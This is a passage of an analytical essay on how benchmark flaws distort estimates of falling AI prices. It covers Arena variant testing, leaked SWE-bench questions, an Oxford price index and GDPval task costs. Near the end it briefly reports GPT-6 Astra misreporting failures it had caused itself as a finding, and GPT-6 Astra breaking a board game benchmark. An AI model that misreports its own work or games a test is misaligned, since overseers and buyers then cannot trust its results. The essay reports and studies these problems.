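The threshold may also drift. Arena ratings compare models with each other, and once the site retires an old model, nobody votes on it again, while the mix of prompts keeps changing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In the paper's simulation with four models, retiring one before the mix of tasks changed was enough to reorder the ranking. A price series that holds an old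 model's rating fixed therefore relies on comparisons made with an earlier mix of prompts.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in April 2025. In the launch text, which Willison quotes, Meta promised "a best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and cited an Arena rating of 1,417, enough for second place. Meta attributed that rating to "an experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. Two days later, LMArena said that Meta had customised the experimental version to optimise for human preference and should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's battles and added the public version to the site, as Willison also records.

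Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the public version came 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Epoch AI's table from earlier that year gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a rating of 1,260 or 1,301, depending on the version. The public Maverick therefore probably rated at least 100 points below the experimental one. A price study that matched the experimental version's 1,417 rating with the public model's price would have recorded a price at which nobody could buy a model with that rating.

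Voters liked the experimental version partly for its presentation. The Arena has an option called style control, which estimates how much voters favour long or heavily formatted answers and removes that effect from the ratings. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth with style control on. That is much smaller than the drop to 32nd, so length and formatting probably explain only a small part of the difference. Meta could also have tuned the tone or friendliness of the answers, which style control would not correct for.

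The Arena rank of 32nd may understate how good the public model was. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks. The two lists cover different models, so the ranks are not directly comparable, but the Arena can underrate an untuned model as well as overrate a tuned one.

### Private tests and vote data

Singh and colleagues looked more widely at how developers used the Arena. They combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they say their study grew out of Cohere's experience there.

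Singh and colleagues found that some developers tested many unnamed versions of a model before release and published only one. Meta tested 27 on the main Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The startup Reka tested one, and no academic lab tested any. Developers whose models appear more often also see more of the public's prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google's 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined.

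To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples in this stage from Arena battles. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
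| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. All three copies have the same number of parameters, so they should cost about the same per token to run. On an Arena-style measure, the price of a given capability level would appear to fall solely because of the training data.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the 112% gain is no evidence about ratings based on human votes. The objection is fair about the size of the gain. If human voters had judged the same way, the gain would equal about 200 rating points, but the experiment gives no reason to expect exactly that number. Some of the gain may also be a real improvement in chatting, which MMLU doesn't measure. Still, one month's Arena prompts help a developer predict the next month's, because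 some repeat. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

LMArena also denies giving large companies preferential treatment. It says any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But it promised to state explicitly in a future policy that developers may test several variants. It puts open models' share of the data at 40.9% and accuses the study of counting only 8.8%. Most of that disagreement is over which models count as open, since the study's own figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

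### The best of n variants

Even if every variant is equally good, publishing the highest-rated one raises the expected rating, because each rating includes some luck. Against evenly matched opponents, a win rate measured over v votes has a standard error of 0.5/√v. One percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 rating points, so the standard error of the rating is roughly 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000. If R is the true rating and σ the standard error, then

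expected rating of the best variant = R + m(n) × σ

where m(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 variants m is about 2.0.

| Variants tested | Expected gain after 1,000 votes each | Expected gain after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

LMArena's own simulation, based on real Arena data, produced a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues give much larger but inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, points out that Singh and colleagues drew their simulated ratings from a bell curve whose width they chose themselves, and that this width determines the result. The criticism seems right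 about gains that come from luck.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the Arena, which rated them 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the error ranges overlap. With standard errors of about 11 points, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer that submits several models and picks the one with the highest score can gain from this noise alone.

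However, variants of one model may not be independent tries, because they tend to miss the same questions on a fixed test. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that 27 related variants can be equivalent to as few as 5 independent ones or as many as 19. That would reduce the 22-point gain to between 13 and 20 points. The reduction should be smaller on the Arena, where different people with different prompts vote on each variant.

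These gains can make a cheap model appear to reach a threshold when it is really just below it. If its true rating is 20 points too low, a single submission has a 3% chance of appearing to reach the threshold after 1,000 votes, but the best of 27 has a 61% chance. The gains also shift dates. The two 2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash both cost $0.13, and the rating rose from 1,227 in May to 1,271 in September, or about 10 points a month. At that pace, a 22-point gain makes a cheap model appear to cross a threshold about two months early. If the price of a level really falls tenfold in 12 months but appears to do so in 10, the measured annual factor rises from 10 to about 16 (from a log rate of 2.30 to 2.76). The error cancels if the expensive model that set the threshold had the same gain.

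The effect of luck on a model's rating shrinks as people cast new votes. If the Arena pools old and new votes, a 22-point excess from the first 1,000 votes falls to about 7 points after 2,000 more. A price study can avoid most of this bias by using ratings from months after release instead of launch ratings.

New votes don't remove the effect of choosing a variant that voters really do prefer. Singh and colleagues submitted two different variants of a larger Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,097 and 1,059. Suppose the true ratings of a developer's variants have a standard deviation of 15 points, on top of the 11 points of luck. The best of 27 then gains about 37 points on average, of which 24 are permanent. LMArena regards the permanent part as a benefit. Its team said in a statement on X, quoted by The Decoder, that it is "a positive thing" if such testing helps models fit the preferences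 of millions of people. That may be true for a chat product, but if the variants differ mainly in manner, the permanent gain makes a given level of capability look cheaper than it is. The gap of at least 100 points between the two Mavericks, equivalent to ten months or more at the pace of Gemini 1.5 Flash, suggests that tuning matters far more than luck.

### What has changed since

In September 2025 the site began marking ratings from anonymous pre-release testing as preliminary until enough people had voted on the public model. Arena's April 2026 policy also requires a developer who shows a model there before release to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If it isn't, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. These rules address the Maverick problem, but the policy still allows developers to test several variants privately, and Arena still shares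 conversation data with them.

According to Hays and colleagues, private testing gives no advantage from luck if the public rating uses only fresh votes. A developer can get around that rule by publicly releasing several near-identical models. In simulations based on Arena ratings from January 2026, releasing one extra copy raised some models by seven or more places. Their model of developers' incentives also covers leaderboards restricted to models below a given cost, where a cheap model can win without being the best overall. They propose that developers rank their own models in advance. If a lower-ranked model then got a higher rating, the site would lower that rating to match the model ranked above it, so a lucky copy would gain nothing.

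*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested other ways to manipulate such rankings, using a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes. Adding ten copies of a chosen rival lifted one model from 19th place to 4th, because it beat that rival more reliably than other models did. Voting strategically or asking questions in a model's best language also worked, and a combination of methods moved a model by up to 45 places. The larger shifts took up to 10,000 added votes, which the operators of a live site would probably notice. Arena has filtered out votes from users with statistically abnormal patterns since September 2025. The attacks were simulated, so they show that the ratings are vulnerable but not that anyone has exploited this.

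Arena keeps finding new influences on votes. In August 2025 it stopped applying its usual style correction to search models, because style affected votes on them differently. In May 2026, when it began to count votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records corrections for both. Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked AI agents partly by what happens in a session, such as whether users download the files an agent makes or have to ask again. Those signals reflect useful work more closely than a preference between two answers does, but Arena redefined two of them that autumn, which shifted many models' scores. A price series built on them would need the recalculated scores for earlier dates, which Arena has promised to publish.

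## Leaked test questions: SWE-bench Verified and an Oxford price index

Arena voters write new prompts every day, so a developer can train for next month's questions only by predicting them. Most price studies use benchmarks with fixed questions, where contamination is the bigger worry. It distorts a price estimate most when cheap, recent models were trained on more of the questions than the expensive model that set the threshold.

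### How questions leak

Developers train models on huge collections of public web pages, which can include benchmark questions. The benchmark's makers usually publish the files, researchers quote questions in papers, and users post solutions. Many questions were online before the benchmark existed. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, 38% of benchmarks reuse existing benchmarks or exams.

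Benchmark makers can put the files behind a password or add a canary string, a unique run of characters that marks a document so developers can keep it out of training data. Neither protects a question once someone copies it into a forum post without the string. Filters that search for matching words, like the one the Phi-4 team used, can miss reworded questions.

### How to detect a leak

The most direct check for leaked questions is a new test of the same kind that no model can have seen. The November 2024 mathematics contests served this purpose for Phi-4. But it is hard to make the new test exactly as difficult as the old one. Stewart reports that Epoch AI had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game released nearly a decade ago, and its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. However, the sequel's hardest setting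 is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't rule out that prior exposure to the original helped Astra.

Human results allow a rough correction for the difference in difficulty. Top players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel, so their odds are about 3.4 times as high in the sequel. If Astra's odds had risen by the same multiple, its win rate would have gone from 17% to about 41%. It won 35%, so any advantage from knowing the original was probably small.

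An investigator can also ask a model to recite test material. A model that reproduces a long passage word for word was almost certainly trained on it. Failing to recite it proves little, because a model may have learned something useful from a page without being able to quote it.

Release dates provide a third check, because a model released before a benchmark can't have trained on it. If models released after the benchmark do better on it than earlier models that match them on other tests, a leak is one likely reason. The comparison needs plenty of models from before the benchmark, and the oldest benchmarks have hardly any. Later models may also have become better at that kind of question for legitimate reasons.

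### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench measures whether a model can repair real software. Each problem is a fault that a user reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It never sees the tests that decide whether it passes. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, while others check that the rest of the program still works.

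The first version of SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and included many problems whose tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three engineers on each, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Developers soon quoted scores on it at almost every major launch. OpenAI stopped reporting these scores in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The highest score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark.

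At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 (59.4%).

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that the task doesn't specify | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the task doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The task never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another problem, the original programmer fixed three faults at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

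If those 82 problems are impossible and the other 418 are sound, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score 83.6%. The best model was already within three points of that. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points. One of them, from the Django project, requires a parameter called edit_only, which the task doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

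OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 was given the official fix and had 15 turns to draw out details, and OpenAI checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. For some problems, each model could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the task. Gemini 3 Flash could produce the corrected code, with its line numbers, from a problem's identifier alone.

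The published examples differ in strength as evidence. GPT-5.2 and Gemini reproduced code that the fix had added, which a model doesn't see when it attempts the task. Opus 4.5 recited a comment and four lines of code that the fix had removed. Every model receives that old code with the task, so memorizing it helps little. OpenAI also doesn't say how many problems each model showed strong recall on. Its conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark therefore rests mostly on the 31 near-impossible problems.

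A model trained on Django's current code and release notes will have learned many of the fixes, even if every SWE-bench file was removed from its training data.

Suppose we track the price of scoring 70%, and a model that costs $10 a run solves 350 of the 500 problems without any leaked information. A year later, a second model does the same for $5. A third costs $2 and solves only 325 problems on ability, but it solves another 31 because the hidden requirements leaked into its training data. Its score of 71% passes the threshold, so the measured price falls from $10 to $2, while the price of the ability falls only to $5. Much of this error would cancel if the $10 model had the same advantage, but OpenAI tested only recent models, so its audit can't show how much the advantage has grown. The MIT study's estimate on this benchmark, which was compatible with no decline in price, has the same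 problem.

Some of the benchmark's tests are also too weak to catch a wrong fix. OpenAI's audit wasn't looking for this fault, because it covered problems that o3 tended to fail. Scores also depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changes GPT-5's result by up to 11% and the result of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15%. Both figures are larger than the rise in the record score over the six months before the audit.

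### The replacement was flawed too

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks, as a substitute. It ran the same kind of recall test on SWE-Bench Pro and found that leaks were rarer and no model could produce a complete official fix. But scores also climbed quickly on this benchmark, with the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks rising from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

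In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken ones. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

At that rate, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so the best model's 80.3% must include at least 75 broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, which the agents found in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. To pass the others, the model must have met the hidden requirements by guessing or through earlier exposure to them, unless the tasks were less broken than the reviewers thought. The price of scoring 75% on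 SWE-Bench Pro is therefore partly the price of passing broken tasks.

### An index for the whole market

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether an estimate that combines dozens of benchmarks is safer. The paper's November 2026 version replaces the figures in the first version. The study links 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale fitted to 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. The prices are per token, mostly from archived web pages, with the input price weighted three times as heavily as the output price.

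The first equation turns scores into capability:

logit(s_mk) = a_k × (θ_m − d_k) + ε_mk

Here s_mk is the score of model m on benchmark k, θ_m is the model's capability, d_k is the benchmark's difficulty, a_k is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and ε_mk is random error. A model's score depends on how far its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty, and this difference counts for more when a_k is larger. With a_k equal to 1, a model of capability 1 should score about 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 0 and 50% on one of difficulty 1.

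No model has scores on all 64 tests, and developers stop using old tests as new ones appear. Zhu therefore fitted ten "anchor" benchmarks first and held them fixed while placing everything else on the scale. Each anchor has scores from both before and after July 2024, so it links older models to newer ones.

The second equation relates price to capability:

log(p_et) = α + β × θ_e + δ_t + ε_et

In this equation, p_et is the price in month t of listing e, which is one model sold by one provider. The constant α sets the general level, β is the increase in log price for each extra unit of capability, and ε_et is again random error. The month effect, δ_t, is the level of prices in month t after allowing for capability, so a fall in δ_t is the quality-adjusted decline. Zhu fits the equation to overlapping 13-month windows and joins the results, because the premium for capability changes over time.

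From January 2025 to July 2026, this index fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7 (a log rate of 0.51 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89). The matched-model indices, which follow each model's own price, fell by a factor of only 1.07 a year (a log rate of 0.07). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in its consumer price index.

The average posted price rose over these months, by 0.07 a year in logs. But the models on sale also became more capable, and at the going premium for capability, that improvement was equivalent to a price fall of 0.58 a year, leaving a net decline of 0.51. Matched-model indices don't capture this improvement because it arrives with new models. Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 there was no measurable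 decline.

The first version of *The Price of Intelligence* gave a rate of 0.73 because it also covered August 2026. Prices for that month came from current web pages instead of archived ones, and nearly all the listings changed. But the median price change was zero for the 203 models with prices in both July and August, so the apparent fall in August came mostly from the change of source. At the revised rate, the quality-adjusted price of AI fell slightly more slowly than the cost of DNA sequencing, instead of slightly faster.

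### The same ranking with different spacing

Zhu then checked each anchor for bias between models from different years. A benchmark may have leaked if models from one year score higher on it than their capability predicts, while models from another year score lower. Six anchors failed this check: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, the school mathematics test GSM8K, the common-sense tests HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and the school science test ARC, which is unrelated to ARC-AGI.

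Dropping these six hardly changes the ranking of the 496 models, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scales. However, the price decline can change a lot. The table below shows annual factors in brackets after the log rates, and 95% intervals in the last column.

| Treatment of error in capability | All ten anchors | Without the flagged six | Drop in log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
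| Plausible values | 0.51 (1.7) | 0.34 (1.4) | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (2.1) | 0.35 (1.4) | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Point estimate | 0.89 (2.4) | 0.38 (1.5) | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

The treatments handle uncertainty about each model's capability differently. The point-estimate method treats the best estimate as exact. Regression calibration moves uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered the data in the same month. The plausible-values method, which Zhu chose in advance, draws 20 possible capabilities for each model, computes the index for each draw and averages the results. The draws don't use prices, which weakens the measured link between price and capability and so lowers the estimated decline. Under this method, the effect of dropping the six anchors is too uncertain to establish.

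Three invented models show how a ranking can survive while the price decline changes.

| Model | On sale | Price | Capability on all tests | Capability without suspect tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | This January | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | This January | $4 | 1 | 2 |
| C | Next January | $4 | 2 | 3 |

On all the tests, B is one unit better than A and costs four times as much, so each unit of capability quadruples the price. A model as capable as C would have cost $16 this January. C costs $4 a year later, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by a factor of four, a log rate of 1.39.

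Now suppose the cheap model A had seen some of the questions, which made it look closer to B than it is. Without the suspect tests, B is two units better than A, so each unit only doubles the price. A model as capable as C would have cost $8 this January, so the price has halved, a log rate of 0.69. The models are still in the order A, B, C, and C is still one unit better than B, but the decline in logs is half as large because the measured gap between A and B has doubled.

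The real data showed a similar pattern. With point estimates, dropping the six anchors barely changed the average improvement in the models on sale, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations, but the premium per standard deviation of capability fell from 1.00 to 0.48. Zhu concludes that agreement on model rankings guarantees nothing about the distances between models.

Studies that look for the cheapest model above a threshold don't depend on those distances in the same way. If the threshold is GPT-4's score, only which models score at least that high matters. But even a correlation of 0.998 among 496 models is compatible with a typical (root-mean-square) shift of about nine places in the ranking. A cheap model that moves from nine places below the threshold to just above it can set the market price.

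### How much the flags prove

The flags do not prove contamination. Zhu planned as the main test a comparison between models from before and after a benchmark's release, but this was impossible for seven of the ten anchors because almost every model in the data came out after the release. The six flags come from the weaker comparison between calendar years. Models from different years differ in more than their exposure to test questions. Reasoning models, for instance, may have improved more at science questions than at common-sense ones, which could trigger a flag without any leak. Developers also reported 40% of the anchor scores themselves.

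The before-and-after test flagged three of the remaining four anchors (WeirdML, a mock AIME and METR's tests of how long a task a model can handle). The fourth, the harder set of MATH problems, has no flag, but it was too old for that test. The exercise therefore shows how strongly the index depends on six old benchmarks, but not how much leaked questions distorted it. SWE-bench Verified is among the 64 benchmarks, but the main test can't be run on it because the data include no models from before its release.

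The data are also too limited to show whether the price of a completed task fell. Artificial Analysis counted the tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months. Depending on the method, the log price per task rises by 0.79 or 0.31 a year or falls by 0.48, and every interval includes zero. The task data cover only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's 2026 cost frontier, so they can't be used to test Epoch's estimate of 13 times a year.

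Zhu's index tracks all posted prices, including those of models that few people buy, while Epoch AI tracks the lowest price at each capability level. That difference can't explain the whole gap between factors of 1.7 and 13. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, even the lowest price per token in Zhu's data fell by a factor of only about 1.6 a year (0.46 in logs). Above the 75th percentile, it fell by a factor of 2.3 (0.84 in logs). Those capability levels were ageing throughout the period, which slows the decline, and price per token misses the savings when models need fewer tokens.

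The index also falls faster when models are weighted by use. For 56 models with usage records from OpenRouter in 2025, an unweighted version fell at a log rate of 1.94 a year, or by a factor of 7. When Zhu weighted those models by how many tokens customers used, the rate rose to 3.07, a factor of 22. This small group from one marketplace may not be typical, but the result suggests that an unweighted index understates the fall in price for the models people actually use.

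### The price decline on a little-known test

If leaked questions caused most of the measured decline, prices should fall much more slowly on tests that few people know. One such test, WeirdML, consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, for which a model writes code, sees the result and tries again. The cost of reaching a fixed score on WeirdML halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025.

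Three ways of fitting the trend give halving times of 2.4, 2.0 and 1.7 months. The corresponding annual factors are about 33, 65 and 146 (log rates of 3.51, 4.18 and 4.98), all well above Epoch AI's average of 13. The costs are for whole tasks, so they include any thinking tokens.

GPT-4's level of performance on WeirdML cost about $0.60 a task in June 2023. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model released in December 2024, reached it for about $0.0014, a 430-fold fall. Over those 18 months, the price fell by a factor of about 57 a year. But the price of the Llama run dates from the summer of 2025, and hosts may have charged more when the model was new. Even if $0.0014 became available only in June 2025, the price still fell by a factor of about 21 a year (a log rate of 3.03).

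Aider Polyglot, a better-known coding test, uses 225 exercises from the public practice site Exercism, so models have had more chance to see its material than WeirdML's. A regression of cost on date gives almost the same halving time on both tests, 2.4 months. A fit that allows for scatter in both cost and date gives 1.4 months on Aider Polyglot and 2.0 on WeirdML. We would expect a shorter halving time on Aider Polyglot if leaks speed up the apparent decline, but the Aider data cover only about a year and the uncertainty is much larger than the difference between the two estimates.

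WeirdML is therefore good evidence that leaked questions do not account for most of the price decline, at least in coding. It is weaker evidence about general ability, because developers train models heavily on tasks that a computer can check. Zhu's before-and-after test also flagged WeirdML, but the simplest version of the test, which looks for a uniform shift in scores after the benchmark's release, found no significant shift (p = 0.57).

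### Benchmark audits

Most benchmarks have never had an audit like the one OpenAI gave SWE-bench Verified. In October 2026 Epoch AI began publishing reviews of other organisations' benchmarks. According to Stewart, a batch announced later that month rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", while four others didn't provide enough information for a verdict. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are, but it is a bad sign that outsiders could not judge half of them. Epoch AI's own tests can fail too, as when GPT-6 Astra found a way to break its board game benchmark.

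Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. It would list audit results, hidden test requirements and any checks for leaks, and give each model a second score on a cleaner subset of the questions. The second score would be especially useful to price studies, because a cheap model that passes the threshold on the full benchmark but not on the cleaner subset shouldn't set the market price.

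Even small errors in a benchmark can change which model sets the price. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and found 63 wrong answer keys (1.2% of the questions), according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). In Epoch AI's 2025 study, Phi-4 missed GPT-4's level on MMLU by a similar margin, about one point.

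## Tests and real work: GDPval and simulated cyber attacks

Even a benchmark with no leaked questions and a correct answer key can be much easier than the work it is meant to represent. An exam question contains everything the model needs, a computer marks the answer, and a mistake loses one point. Someone who commissions a report has to explain what they want, find the right files, read the result and deal with the consequences of any errors. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add that benchmark makers usually aim to separate new models from old ones rather than to test whether an employer would accept the work, and that they prefer tasks that are easy to grade.

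The price of a test score therefore leaves out much of the price of the work. There is little data on the missing part, and the Oxford index could not determine whether the price of a completed task was rising or falling. OpenAI's GDPval gives a rough estimate for office work.

### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks that professionals had written from their own work. The professionals, who had 14 years of experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks covering 44 occupations. Each task is a request, often with reference files, and the answer is a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The 220 tasks that OpenAI published take a professional an average of 404 minutes each, which costs $361 at median US wages.

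Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the model's work with the human's without being told which is which. A comparison takes over an hour. The blinding is imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Two graders agree only 71% of the time. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Much stronger models have come out since, so that score is only of historical interest, but the paper's method for counting costs still applies.

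GDPval is closer to paid work than an exam is, but it still spells out each task in full. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. The benchmark also excludes tasks that require talking to colleagues or using a company's own software.

### The price of an accepted result

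GPT-5 charged about $0.76 for a task that cost $361 when a professional did it, a ratio of 474. That comparison assumes the buyer accepts whatever the model produces. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate the cost when an expert reviews the model's product and, if it isn't good enough, does the task from scratch:

expected cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's fee, R is the cost of the review, H is the cost of a professional doing the task, and w is the probability that the expert prefers the model's product to the human one. A review takes 109 minutes on average and costs $86. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so the expected cost is

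$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307

The professional now costs only 1.18 times as much as the model. If the price of running the model fell 100-fold, to less than a cent, the total would fall from $307 to $306.

A buyer could instead keep asking for new versions until the expert accepts one. That costs (M + R) / w, which is the cost of pass with the price of checking included. For GPT-5 this is $222, nearly all of it for reviews, so making the model 100 times cheaper saves only about $2. The table gives both figures for the paper's four OpenAI models, recalculated from the paper's averages.

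| Model | Win rate | Model's fee | One try, then a professional | Retry until accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 | $689 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 | $297 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 | $222 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5 the fee rose elevenfold while the cost of an accepted result fell, so a price series based on the fee would wrongly show an increase. A model saves money only if its win rate exceeds (M + R) / H, which is about 24% here. Using GPT-4o cost more than leaving the whole task to the professional, so when it came out the cheapest way to get an accepted result was the professional alone, at $361. When GPT-5 came out 15 months later, the cheapest way cost $222, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year (a log rate of 0.39).

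The formula also sets a floor on cost, because even a model that always won would need an $86 review. It could therefore be at most 4.2 times cheaper than the professional. At Epoch AI's average rate of 13-fold a year, the price of reaching a given test score falls by more than 4.2-fold in seven months.

Some of the paper's assumptions overstate the model's cost. The formula treats every product that fails to win as worthless, but when other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing products, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. Most of the others were usable but inferior. If the buyer redoes only the bad or catastrophic ones, and the same share holds for everything that didn't win, the expected cost drops from $307 to about $151. Reviewers would also get faster with practice, and employers often pay someone to check a professional's work too.

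However, the formula leaves out the damage from errors that reviewers miss. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, which is roughly one in 55 of all its work products. If reviewers missed a tenth of these and each one cost the buyer $10,000, they would add $18 to the average cost of a task, or 24 times GPT-5's fee.

The floor would disappear if AI could do the review. With a reliable check for $1, retrying until GPT-5 succeeded would cost about $4.50, and cheaper tokens would matter again. OpenAI's automated grader is far from reliable enough. It agrees with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement between humans, but its task is only to pick the better of two products, which is easier than confirming that one of them is fit to send to a client.

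### Leading models on real tasks in 2026

Epoch AI has since tested newer models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It grades each result against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of those results had they come from an employee. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's broad capability index, met the standard for an employee's work.

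Some of the mistakes would be hard to catch without a careful review. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite being given many examples of Epoch AI's style, whereas a human designer made a simple one.

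On these tasks, an acceptable result without human help could not be bought at any price. The price of meeting 65% of the requirements may be falling quickly, but that buys only a draft. A draft has some value, because fixing one can be faster than starting from nothing. The tasks also come from a single organisation with its own house style, and human employees have to revise their work too.

The 65% average also understates progress because it leaves out a task that a model can already do. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. For an employer, the price of a finished chart changed abruptly when the model became good enough to use, not gradually as scores rose.

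The best models' fees are no longer trivial either. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites measurements by Artificial Analysis in which Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 and took 45 minutes per benchmark task. If a model with that fee won 80% of the time on tasks like those in GDPval, the expected cost would be $26.54 + $86 + $72, or about $185. A 100-fold cut in the fee would lower that cost by 14%, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5, but most of the cost would still be for human work.

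Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. They criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark covers fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The cheapest model that does acceptable work therefore depends on the kind of work, and an average over many fields can hide this.

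### Cyber tasks and the token budget

Some dangerous work costs almost nothing to review. An attacker can see whether a break-in worked, much as a programmer can see whether a test passes. Falling token prices therefore matter more for cyber attacks than for office work.
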